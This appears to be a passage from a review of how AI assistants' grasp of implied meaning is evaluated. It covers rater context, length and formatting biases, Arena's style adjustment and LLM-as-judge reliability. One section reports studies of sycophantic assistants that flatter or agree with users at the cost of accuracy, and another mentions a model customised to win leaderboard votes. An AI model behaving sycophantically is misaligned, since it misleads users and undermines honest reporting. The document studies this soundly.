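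| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

When only the raters had context, the model judges reversed their verdicts on all three pairs, although Claude's original lead was tiny. People reversed their verdicts on two pairs, but only when the models being judged also had the context.

Those two reversals in human verdicts suggest that GPT-4o and Gemma used the context better than their rivals did, which a test with bare requests cannot measure. They don't show that people had misjudged the original responses, because the models had written new ones. The numbers are also small. Leaving out requests with no majority, GPT-4o went from seven wins behind Gemini on 82 requests to 18 ahead on 91.

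Context also changed the reasons raters gave. The share of reasons about surface features such as style, tone and length fell by five to seven percentage points, and raters more often cited relevance, correctness or completeness. But raters who received context had to check each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. This checklist may have drawn their attention to content, whatever the context was. Researchers could test this by also giving a checklist to raters without context.

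### Who is asking about coffee?

Raters can favour a response that serves fewer people. Suppose 100 people ask "Is coffee good for you?" Response A describes the antioxidants in coffee and its effect on alertness, under neat headings. Response B says briefly that moderate amounts are fine for most healthy adults, then explains who should be careful.

| Who is asking | Number of people | More useful response |
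|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults who are curious | 40 | A |
| People with high blood pressure | 25 | B |
| People who are pregnant | 20 | B |
| People who sleep badly | 15 | B |

Response B is more useful to 60 of the 100 people. But healthy adults are the largest group, and most raters probably belong to it. If 80% of raters imagine a healthy adult and choose A, and the rest choose B, A's win rate is 80%. If each rater judges on behalf of one person drawn from the table, A's win rate falls to 40%.

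The raters without context reasonably made the most likely guess about who was asking, but the result is misleading because most of them made the same guess. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the 80% more precise but no better as a guide to the people asking.

Adding context corrects the result only if the contexts resemble the real mix of users. Suppose 90 of the 100 people are healthy adults, but researchers give each of the four groups equal weight. A would win only 25% of comparisons despite being more useful to 90% of the people. Malaviya and colleagues got their contexts from models rather than from records of who sends such requests, so their win rates don't measure how well each model serves its actual users.

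The study by Malaviya and colleagues also suggests that raters may overlook some users. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different groups. Gemini gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, those with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings of a smaller sample followed the same pattern moderately well for age and culture but only weakly for income. A rater from one of the well-served groups could easily think that an answer suits everybody.

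### Confidence, length and formatting

Raters may judge an answer by how it sounds when they can't tell what the user needed or can't easily check the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by telling models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked each response for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the response was assertive.

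The models are now long outdated, and the researchers acknowledged that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. Still, the results bear directly on implied meaning, because the list of errors was based partly on Grice's maxims and included going off topic. Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers marked that error. A confident tone therefore seems to hide a false answer better than it hides an irrelevant one. This fits the Alexa study, in which users marked irrelevant answers down much more than false ones.

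Length has influenced ratings more strongly in larger studies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses in late 2023. Participants first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and participants rated each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message, so differences between people or requests could not explain the results.

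The table shows how ratings changed with a typical increase (one standard deviation) in some of the features they measured, holding the others constant:

| Feature of the response | Valued quality it was meant to measure | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
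| Absence of obvious writing defects | Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Five features that the survey had not asked about, including length, formatting and refusal language, explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the measures of all seven qualities people said they valued. People may therefore appear to reward padding despite asking for substance.

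But the measures of substance are crude. The one for factual content counts numbers and capitalised words, so a false answer full of dates scores well, and its scores had almost no relationship to how factual participants thought a response was. The measure of relevance compares the response with the user's message, so a literal reply about old laptops slowing down might score as well as one that helps fix the laptop. If a measure misses most of what people value, length can look more important than it is.

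Chen and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation. They replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each response. People who said they valued a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, a link that was almost absent with the text measures. The comparison is imperfect, because those opinions were averages over many people and could also have been influenced by length. Still, part of the gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded comes from how the researchers measured those qualities.

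A more direct way to test the effect of a surface feature is to change it and keep the content the same. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one with markup such as headings and bullet points, the other in plain prose. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. With so few judgements, this preference could be due to chance, and it doesn't suggest that formatting alone decides most human ratings.

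### When agreement feels like understanding

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them, even when disagreement would be more useful. It is a particular problem for judging whether an assistant understood someone, because people may take agreement as a sign of understanding.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chosen assistant had understood them best, but not reliably more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

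*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality. Their stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions was 13% higher.

More flattery doesn't always raise ratings further. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Some used the model without special instructions, and others used a version told to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or "objective", meaning it should put accuracy before agreement.

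The objective version averaged 3.76 out of five for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The sycophantic versions did not differ reliably from the ordinary model on either measure. In a separate test that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the objective version finished with 82% correct, the ordinary model with 60%, and the two sycophantic versions with 45% and 9%.

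Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and never had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasing one. The result therefore doesn't mean that they preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

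People may rate an AI lower when it flatters too obviously. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or moderately supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive.

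People may notice flattery more easily when it concerns someone else's quarrel, so an evaluation that uses only written scenarios could underestimate how much agreement raises ratings in people's own conversations. The most extreme replies were also designed to glorify the user, which may go further than the sycophancy in the other studies.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

These influences matter most on public leaderboards, which people use to compare models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In August 2024, the leaderboard's publisher at the time, LMSYS (2024), introduced a version that adjusts for style.

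The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength. The larger the difference between two models' strengths, the more often the stronger one should win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that the adjustment adds terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style weight × style difference)

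The style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A 20-word gap therefore gives 20/60, or 0.33, when the answers have 40 and 20 words, but 20/1,020, or 0.02, when they have 520 and 500. The site counts tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than whole words, and has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

The calculation estimates model strengths and style weights together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the style term accounts for some of those wins, and the estimated strength of models that write long answers falls. When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

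Answer length can still make a large difference with recent models. In the smaller *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared ten assistants that AI agents had trained and one that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. Longer answers won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

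Before the adjustment, NVIDIA's assistant led the best of the ten by 21 points, which means it should win about 53% of their contests. After the adjustment, the two were level. Carelessness doesn't explain voters' preference for length, because they passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off topic.

Some of the short answers were probably just poor. The lowest-rated assistant wrote more than a fifth of its answers in under 150 characters. After its agent received the votes and trained it further, its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's assistant to 35 below. Either its answers had improved, or the adjustment had removed only part of the advantage of longer answers.

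Another assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so Huang and colleagues conclude that length is "not the whole story". Between the two rounds of voting, the style weight for length also rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. A correction that suits one set of votes may not suit another with different questions, models and voters.

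Tone also affects votes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding tone and emoji to the adjustment moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down and Claude 3.7 up. But a very positive tone had only about an eighth of the weight of length, and the weight of emoji was close to zero.

The Llama result shows why developers' incentives matter. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers can train models to produce features that win votes, even if those features don't help users. An adjustment reduces the reward for the features it covers, but developers can still gain from any it leaves out.

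### When length and tone are part of a good answer

Someone who asks for help starting a vegetable garden needs detail, and someone who describes a bereavement may reasonably expect warmth. Penalising answers for their length or tone can therefore be unfair to the assistant that understood the request better.

Li and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that length may go with real quality, for example when an answer includes the reasoning that led to it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar arena run by the French government, also acknowledges that researchers can't easily separate a bias towards style from a genuine preference.

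One useful test is whether raters' preference for a feature depends on the request. If they favour the longer answer just as strongly for "When does the museum open?" as for the vegetable garden, they are probably not judging how well it suits the user. Chen and colleagues found that the preference for length did vary, so some of it reflects what people wanted. It was stronger after long messages and in conversations about controversial topics, and weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations.

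The standard adjustment can't make this distinction because it uses the same style weights for every request, whether the long answer is about opening hours or a garden plan. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception, in August 2025, when the site stopped adjusting its leaderboard for models that search the web by default because style had different effects there.

An adjusted ranking is therefore best read as an estimate of how models would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting. This is useful for comparing content, but people use an assistant with its usual style, so the unadjusted votes may better predict which one they will like. Huang and colleagues publish both ratings, so readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on style.

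The same reasoning applies to agreement. Yu and Rau's participants responded well to moderate support, so researchers shouldn't treat every sympathetic sentence as sycophancy. A better test would first change only how gently the assistant expresses its judgement, then change only the judgement. Naveed and Fain say researchers still need to separate the two.

### Scores or choices?

The way raters record their opinions can also change the result. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, people called 4% of the comparisons between Claude and Llama a tie when they had no context, but 18% when they had it. If the researchers had made everyone choose a winner, they would have missed that more pairs of responses seemed equally good or equally bad with context.

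Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem if the calculation treats all ties alike. Voters in Huang and colleagues' first round could say that both answers were bad, and did so in 129 of 1,291 accepted votes. The rating method counts such a vote as half a win for each assistant, the same as a tie between two excellent answers, so two assistants that both misunderstood a request would lose nothing relative to each other.

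Scores can show that both responses failed, but people use scales differently. Showing raters several responses together and asking them to score each one can reduce this problem. Hosking and colleagues used this method with two responses at a time, citing earlier research which found that raters agreed with each other most when using it. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from a similar design. The typical gap between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation was 52 points out of 100, so a simple choice would have hidden the strong differences participants expressed.

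Neither method helps if researchers choose unusual pairs, as Hota and Jokinen did for their preference task. The order of the responses can matter too. In some Arena contests that began mid-chat, voters favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena has adjusted for both biases since May 2026.

Asking raters for a separate score for how well the assistant understood the request may not avoid these problems, because raters have trouble judging one quality separately from another. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that models had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly rated these as less relevant, but also as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request.

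*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency, known as a halo effect, among outside raters who read transcripts of people getting recommendations from a chatbot. Many of the raters' separate scores reflected a single general impression. A high score for understanding may therefore mean little more than that the rater liked the reply.

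### Users and outside raters

Outside raters can agree with one another yet misjudge what users thought. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and household repairs. They took 100 conversations that users had rated from one to five and asked three other people to rate the transcripts from the user's point of view.

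The three raters' scores correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' scores. When the researchers reduced the scores to positive (three or more) and negative, the raters agreed with users 61% of the time. The sample had 20 conversations at each score, so calling every conversation positive would have produced 60% agreement.

Ferreira and colleagues think the outside raters were stricter than users, and compare the raters' average of 2.7 with the users' 3.4. But 3.4 is the users' average for all the rated conversations. The outside raters scored a sample with equal numbers of each user score from one to five. The users' average for that sample must be 3.0, so the like-for-like gap is only about 0.3 points. Strictness also can't explain the low correlation, because raters who took a fixed amount off every user's score would still rank the conversations in the same order.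 The raters mostly disagreed with users about which conversations had gone well.

A transcript leaves out much of what users knew, such as whether they were planning to cook or just trying out the assistant. So agreement between outside raters can't replace asking users whether a reply served their purpose, although users can overlook false answers.

Some leaderboards now have the people who wrote the prompts judge the responses. Arena's video leaderboard used to count votes from other people who saw the results on a public chat server, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that compares responses within users' own conversations and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

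### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best direct evidence is for giving raters context, which increased agreement and led them to give more reasons based on content. However, there were no real users to say whether the new verdicts were closer to what they wanted. Agreement was also higher, between 77% and 83%, on requests where one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. This suggests that context helps most when it gives raters something definite to check.

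*PersonaCUABench* (2026) offers some support for telling the judge exactly what the user needed. In this test of agents that operate a computer, a language model played the user and knew the full need behind each request. The model's ratings separated successful results from failures better than ratings from outside the conversation did. Because the user was simulated, the result is stronger evidence for the value of this information than for how real users judge.

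Telling raters what to look for helps less than one might expect. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study were looking for replies that endorsed the poster's view, but often missed them. They made fewer mistakes on replies that contained no endorsement, correctly identifying 86% of them. Attention checks can catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and misjudge the reply.

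Researchers have shown that style adjustment changes rankings, but not that the adjusted rankings better predict which assistant will meet people's needs. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and propose randomised trials. In a trial, researchers could randomly give users a shorter or longer version of the same answer, and measure both whether users got what they wanted and which version they liked.

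An evaluation of implied meaning could also have the user write down privately what they want before seeing any reply. Researchers could show this note to one group of outside raters but not to another, then compare both groups' verdicts with the one the user gives after acting on the answer. None of the studies here used this design, which would show how much of the disagreement between users and raters comes from missing information and how much remains when both know what the request meant.

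## Can a language model replace the human judge?

A language model can do some of the rating, provided researchers first compare its ratings with people's on the same kind of material. In such comparisons on implied meaning, some recent models have agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another, but others have marked down correct readings because the speaker didn't state the meaning explicitly.

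Researchers use LLM judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model scored 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of interview remarks, while human raters scored 60.

To judge implied meaning, a model has to recognise a suitable reply, including one it would not have written. It should also agree with people for the right reasons. Human raters tend to favour longer replies, so a judge that always picked the longer one would often agree with them without understanding the requests.

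### Judging a reply and producing one

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (April 2026), Sieker and Zarrieß tested whether a model that responds well to hints can also tell when another model has done so. They tested 14 models on three tasks, using each model as both a judge and a producer on the same items.

One task used questions with a false presupposition, like "How old is the current king of France?" A good reply is "There is no king of France." To produce it, a model has to detect the false assumption, challenge it instead of supplying an age, and word the correction. A judge only has to recognise that the reply rejects the assumption. The actual questions were in German and about politics. They came from earlier studies in which people had labelled models' replies as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear, and the judges had to match those labels. Only three of the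 14 models did this task, because the earlier studies had no labelled replies from the others.

Another task tested the choice between words such as "the" and "a". "A sun is shining" sounds odd because "a" suggests that there could be several suns. Producers filled a gap with one of two words, and judges decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The remaining task, deduction, has less to do with implied meaning. Producers completed a conclusion by naming a colour that would make it follow from some statements, and judges decided whether a completed conclusion followed.

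The table gives results for six of the models:

| Correct as judge / as producer (%) | False presuppositions: scenarios | False presuppositions: claims | Word choice | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 / 2 | 38 / 10 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 16 | 43 / 21 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 84 | 63 / 38 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
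| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 82 / 100 | 5 / 32 |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Claude's 5% for judging deductions says little about its logic, because it ignored the required answer format in about 95% of cases.

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge better than they produce. Ten of the 14 did so on word choice. But some of the advantage in the other tasks comes from guessing. A judge that picks one of three labels at random will be right a third of the time, so Mistral-7B's 33% is no evidence of ability. Apart from GPT-5, no model judged deductions much better than a coin toss. The prompt also gave the judges the false presupposition, and an LLM judge that has to find it unaided might do worse.

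GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on word choice. They always chose the right word themselves but misjudged 14% and 18% of the completed sentences, respectively.

Average scores don't show whether a model judges and produces well on the same items. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore calculated how often a model produced a correct reply when it had judged the item correctly, and subtracted how often it did so when it had judged the item incorrectly. Suppose a model judges 80 items correctly and 20 incorrectly, and produces a correct reply to 60 of the 80 (75%) and five of the 20 (25%). The difference is 50 percentage points, so its judgement of an item is a useful guide to whether it will produce a correct reply. If the difference were near zero, a correct reply would be about equally likely whether or not the model had judged the item correctly.

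On false presuppositions, the difference for GPT-4o was 94 points in one set of questions and 56 in the other, while for Llama-3.1-8B it was about −16 and −17. On word choice, no model had a positive difference, and GPT-4o's was −36. Some of the negative figures depend on very few items. The most extreme, −72, was for OLMo-2-13B, which had misjudged only about 1% of the sentences. The word-choice results are therefore weak evidence that good judgement goes with bad production, but they give no sign that it goes with good production either.

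This weak alignment means that researchers can't pick a judge by how well it answers questions, or assume that a model that recognises good replies will write them. A model that answers poorly may still judge well. People can often tell that an apology sounds insincere without being able to write a better one, and Mistral-7B judged 96% of the sentences correctly although it chose the right word only 60% of the time.

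Newer models show a similar gap on requests closer to what assistants receive. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 questions in which someone asks for help with an approach that won't solve their problem. In one, a baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the actual problem is that the cakes are still warm.

Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between a reply that mainly answered the literal question and one that addressed the underlying problem. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, they chose the second kind 71% to 84% of the time. When they wrote their own replies to the same questions, they focused on the underlying problem only 35% to 41% of the time.

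The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model would score 50% on the choice by guessing, and the better option reveals the answer. An LLM judge comparing two replies gets the same help if one of them contains the insight, such as letting the cakes cool first. If both replies recommend cornflour, the judge has to work out for itself that both have missed the point.

Yerukola and colleagues found that a model was unreliable when asked outright whether a reply had identified the user's misconception. They got better results by having the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each suggestion in a reply as encouraging the user's plan, steering away from it or encouraging something better. A fixed rule then turned the labels into a verdict. Across the study's measures, the judge agreed with human annotators at least 74% of the time, while the two annotators, who both co-wrote the study,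 agreed with each other at least 95% of the time.

### Where model and human verdicts part

The sharpest disagreement comes from a study that tried to turn Grice's theory into a working computer model. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used GPT-3.5-turbo to decide which of nine conversational expectations a remark had breached, such as the expectation that an answer be relevant or unambiguous. They then put similar questions to 91 people, who mostly saw no breach, whereas GPT-3.5 reported breaches almost everywhere, even in remarks meant literally.

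The study's design may explain part of the contrast. Each person considered only one expectation per remark, while the model considered all nine and so had nine chances to find fault. The prompt also asked the model whether there were strong reasons to "doubt" each expectation, which may have encouraged it to doubt them. GPT-3.5 is also very old, so the result is a poor guide to how often a current model would make this mistake.

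The study is more useful as evidence about a judge's reasons. The complete system, which included these doubtful judgements, still chose the intended meaning more often than the same models did when asked directly. So did a version that skipped the search for breaches. The system could therefore reach the right meaning without identifying breaches as people do. A judge like this might correctly fail a reply but give the developer the wrong explanation of what to fix.

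*PRIMEAPE* (2026) checked language model judges' reasons in several languages by comparing them with the reasons people gave. It found that the judges' explanations covered less of the human reasoning when their verdicts were wrong than when they were correct.

Other judges have been too literal. In the study by Han and colleagues, an interviewer reacted with "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation an average of 4.89 out of five, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it two for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model turned into a description of extensive experience as an educator. People gave that 2.22, but the judge gave it five.

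These were among the largest disagreements in a sample of 60, so they don't show how common the problem is. The judge's definition of faithfulness, which came with a ready-made scoring service from Amazon, also warned against unsupported information, while the human raters' guidelines rewarded interpretations that captured what the speaker implied. Some of the judge's literalism may therefore have come from its instructions, which researchers can change.

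More recent judges have had trouble with very short replies. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated participants' replies in real research interviews on qualities such as clarity and relevance to the question. In ten of the 40 cases where model and human ratings differed most, the participant had said something like "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really." The model rated these replies lower than people did on most of the qualities.

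If an interviewer asks, "So you were there all night?", then "mm-hmm" is a clear and complete answer, but its meaning comes almost entirely from the question. A judge with this tendency could penalise an assistant for answering a simple question briefly. In another 19 of the 40 cases, participants used language specific to their culture or work without explaining it, as when Marines mentioned "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). The 40 cases were the five worst disagreements on each of eight measures, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

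### When models write the test and mark it

Comparing an LLM judge with people is harder to do well if a model also wrote the answers the judge treats as correct. In Yu and colleagues' study of training stages, for example, GPT-4.1 marked models' explanations against references written by GPT-4o, a model from the same developer.

Three of the researchers reviewed the material first and kept only the items all three approved, 650 out of 1,298. This removed bad explanations, but any good ones that GPT-4o had not thought of were still missing. For example, the reference explanation of "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" treats the remark as playful sarcasm about a gym routine. Someone else might hear a weary joke about having no social life. A model that offered this reading could lose marks for differing from GPT-4o, and a model that explained things the way GPT-4o does could gain them.

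The problem would be worse if a model had been trained on answers that a GPT model wrote or ranked. Its scores could then rise during training partly because its explanations had become more like the judge's.

Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's ratings with those of two trained annotators, who rated 50 explanations from each stage of training. The correlation was about 0.85 for the two earlier stages and 0.65 for the final one. These fairly strong correlations make it unlikely that the scores merely reflect a taste that GPT models share. But agreement was weakest for the final versions, which are the most like the assistants people use, possibly because their scores were nearly all high and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. If the annotators worked from the same reference explanations as GPT-4.1, they may also have undervalued readings that those explanations left out.

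XYBench is similarly circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the everyday questions, identified what each user really needed, and judged the replies. For the programming questions, however, Claude inferred the need from human experts' answers, which ties those items to human judgement. Yerukola and colleagues also tried two GPT models as judges and got largely the same results, so the findings don't depend on Claude favouring its own material.

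Model judges from different developers can agree and still share an error. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three human annotators all ranked three experimental settings in the same order. Yet the study concluded that the model judges consistently followed a pattern of their own rather than human judgement.

A better test of implied meaning would get its reference explanations from people, ideally the ones who made the remarks. It would also accept more than one explanation where readers reasonably differ.

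### Do stronger judges agree better with people?

Some recent results are encouraging. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at 0.82 with human assessments on underspecified questions about images. The researchers sampled equally from the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because very good and very bad answers are easy to tell apart. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with two linguists on 79% of judgements about models' reasoning, while the linguists agreed with each other on 89%.

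The most favourable figures come from Ivey and colleagues. On a scale where one means perfect agreement and zero means agreement by chance, GPT-5.4's agreement with people averaged 0.74, and people's agreement with one another averaged 0.70. But the researchers compared GPT-5.4 with the median of three people's ratings, and compared the people with one another individually. A median, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than one person's rating, so the higher average doesn't show that the model matched people's judgements better than people did.

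He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a fairer comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They leave out each human rater in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others. They applied this to ratings of three kinds of software text, such as code summaries. The best model judges from the original studies, including GPT-4, fell below this human baseline overall.

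He and colleagues also explain why a model judge can seem to beat people on disputed items. If researchers select items that a particular group disagreed on, that group's agreement is bound to be low, while an outsider's ratings played no part in the selection. When the team put a person in the outsider's place, that person could seem to beat the group too.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges at evaluating summaries of code. Such summaries contain few hints, so this is only indirect evidence about implied meaning, but it suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of subjective qualities. No published study appears to have compared older judges with the newest ones on implied meaning.

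When LLM judges share a strong preference, they can also conceal disagreement among human readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while only 58% of human votes favoured the reasoning models. If a message is ambiguous, such a panel could hide the disagreement that shows the assistant should have asked for clarification.

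Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to eliminate weak models and having people compare the rest. In their study, the judge and the human raters ranked the same two of five models lowest. One of these often broke off in mid-sentence, which is easy to spot. Among the other three, people ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked it last.
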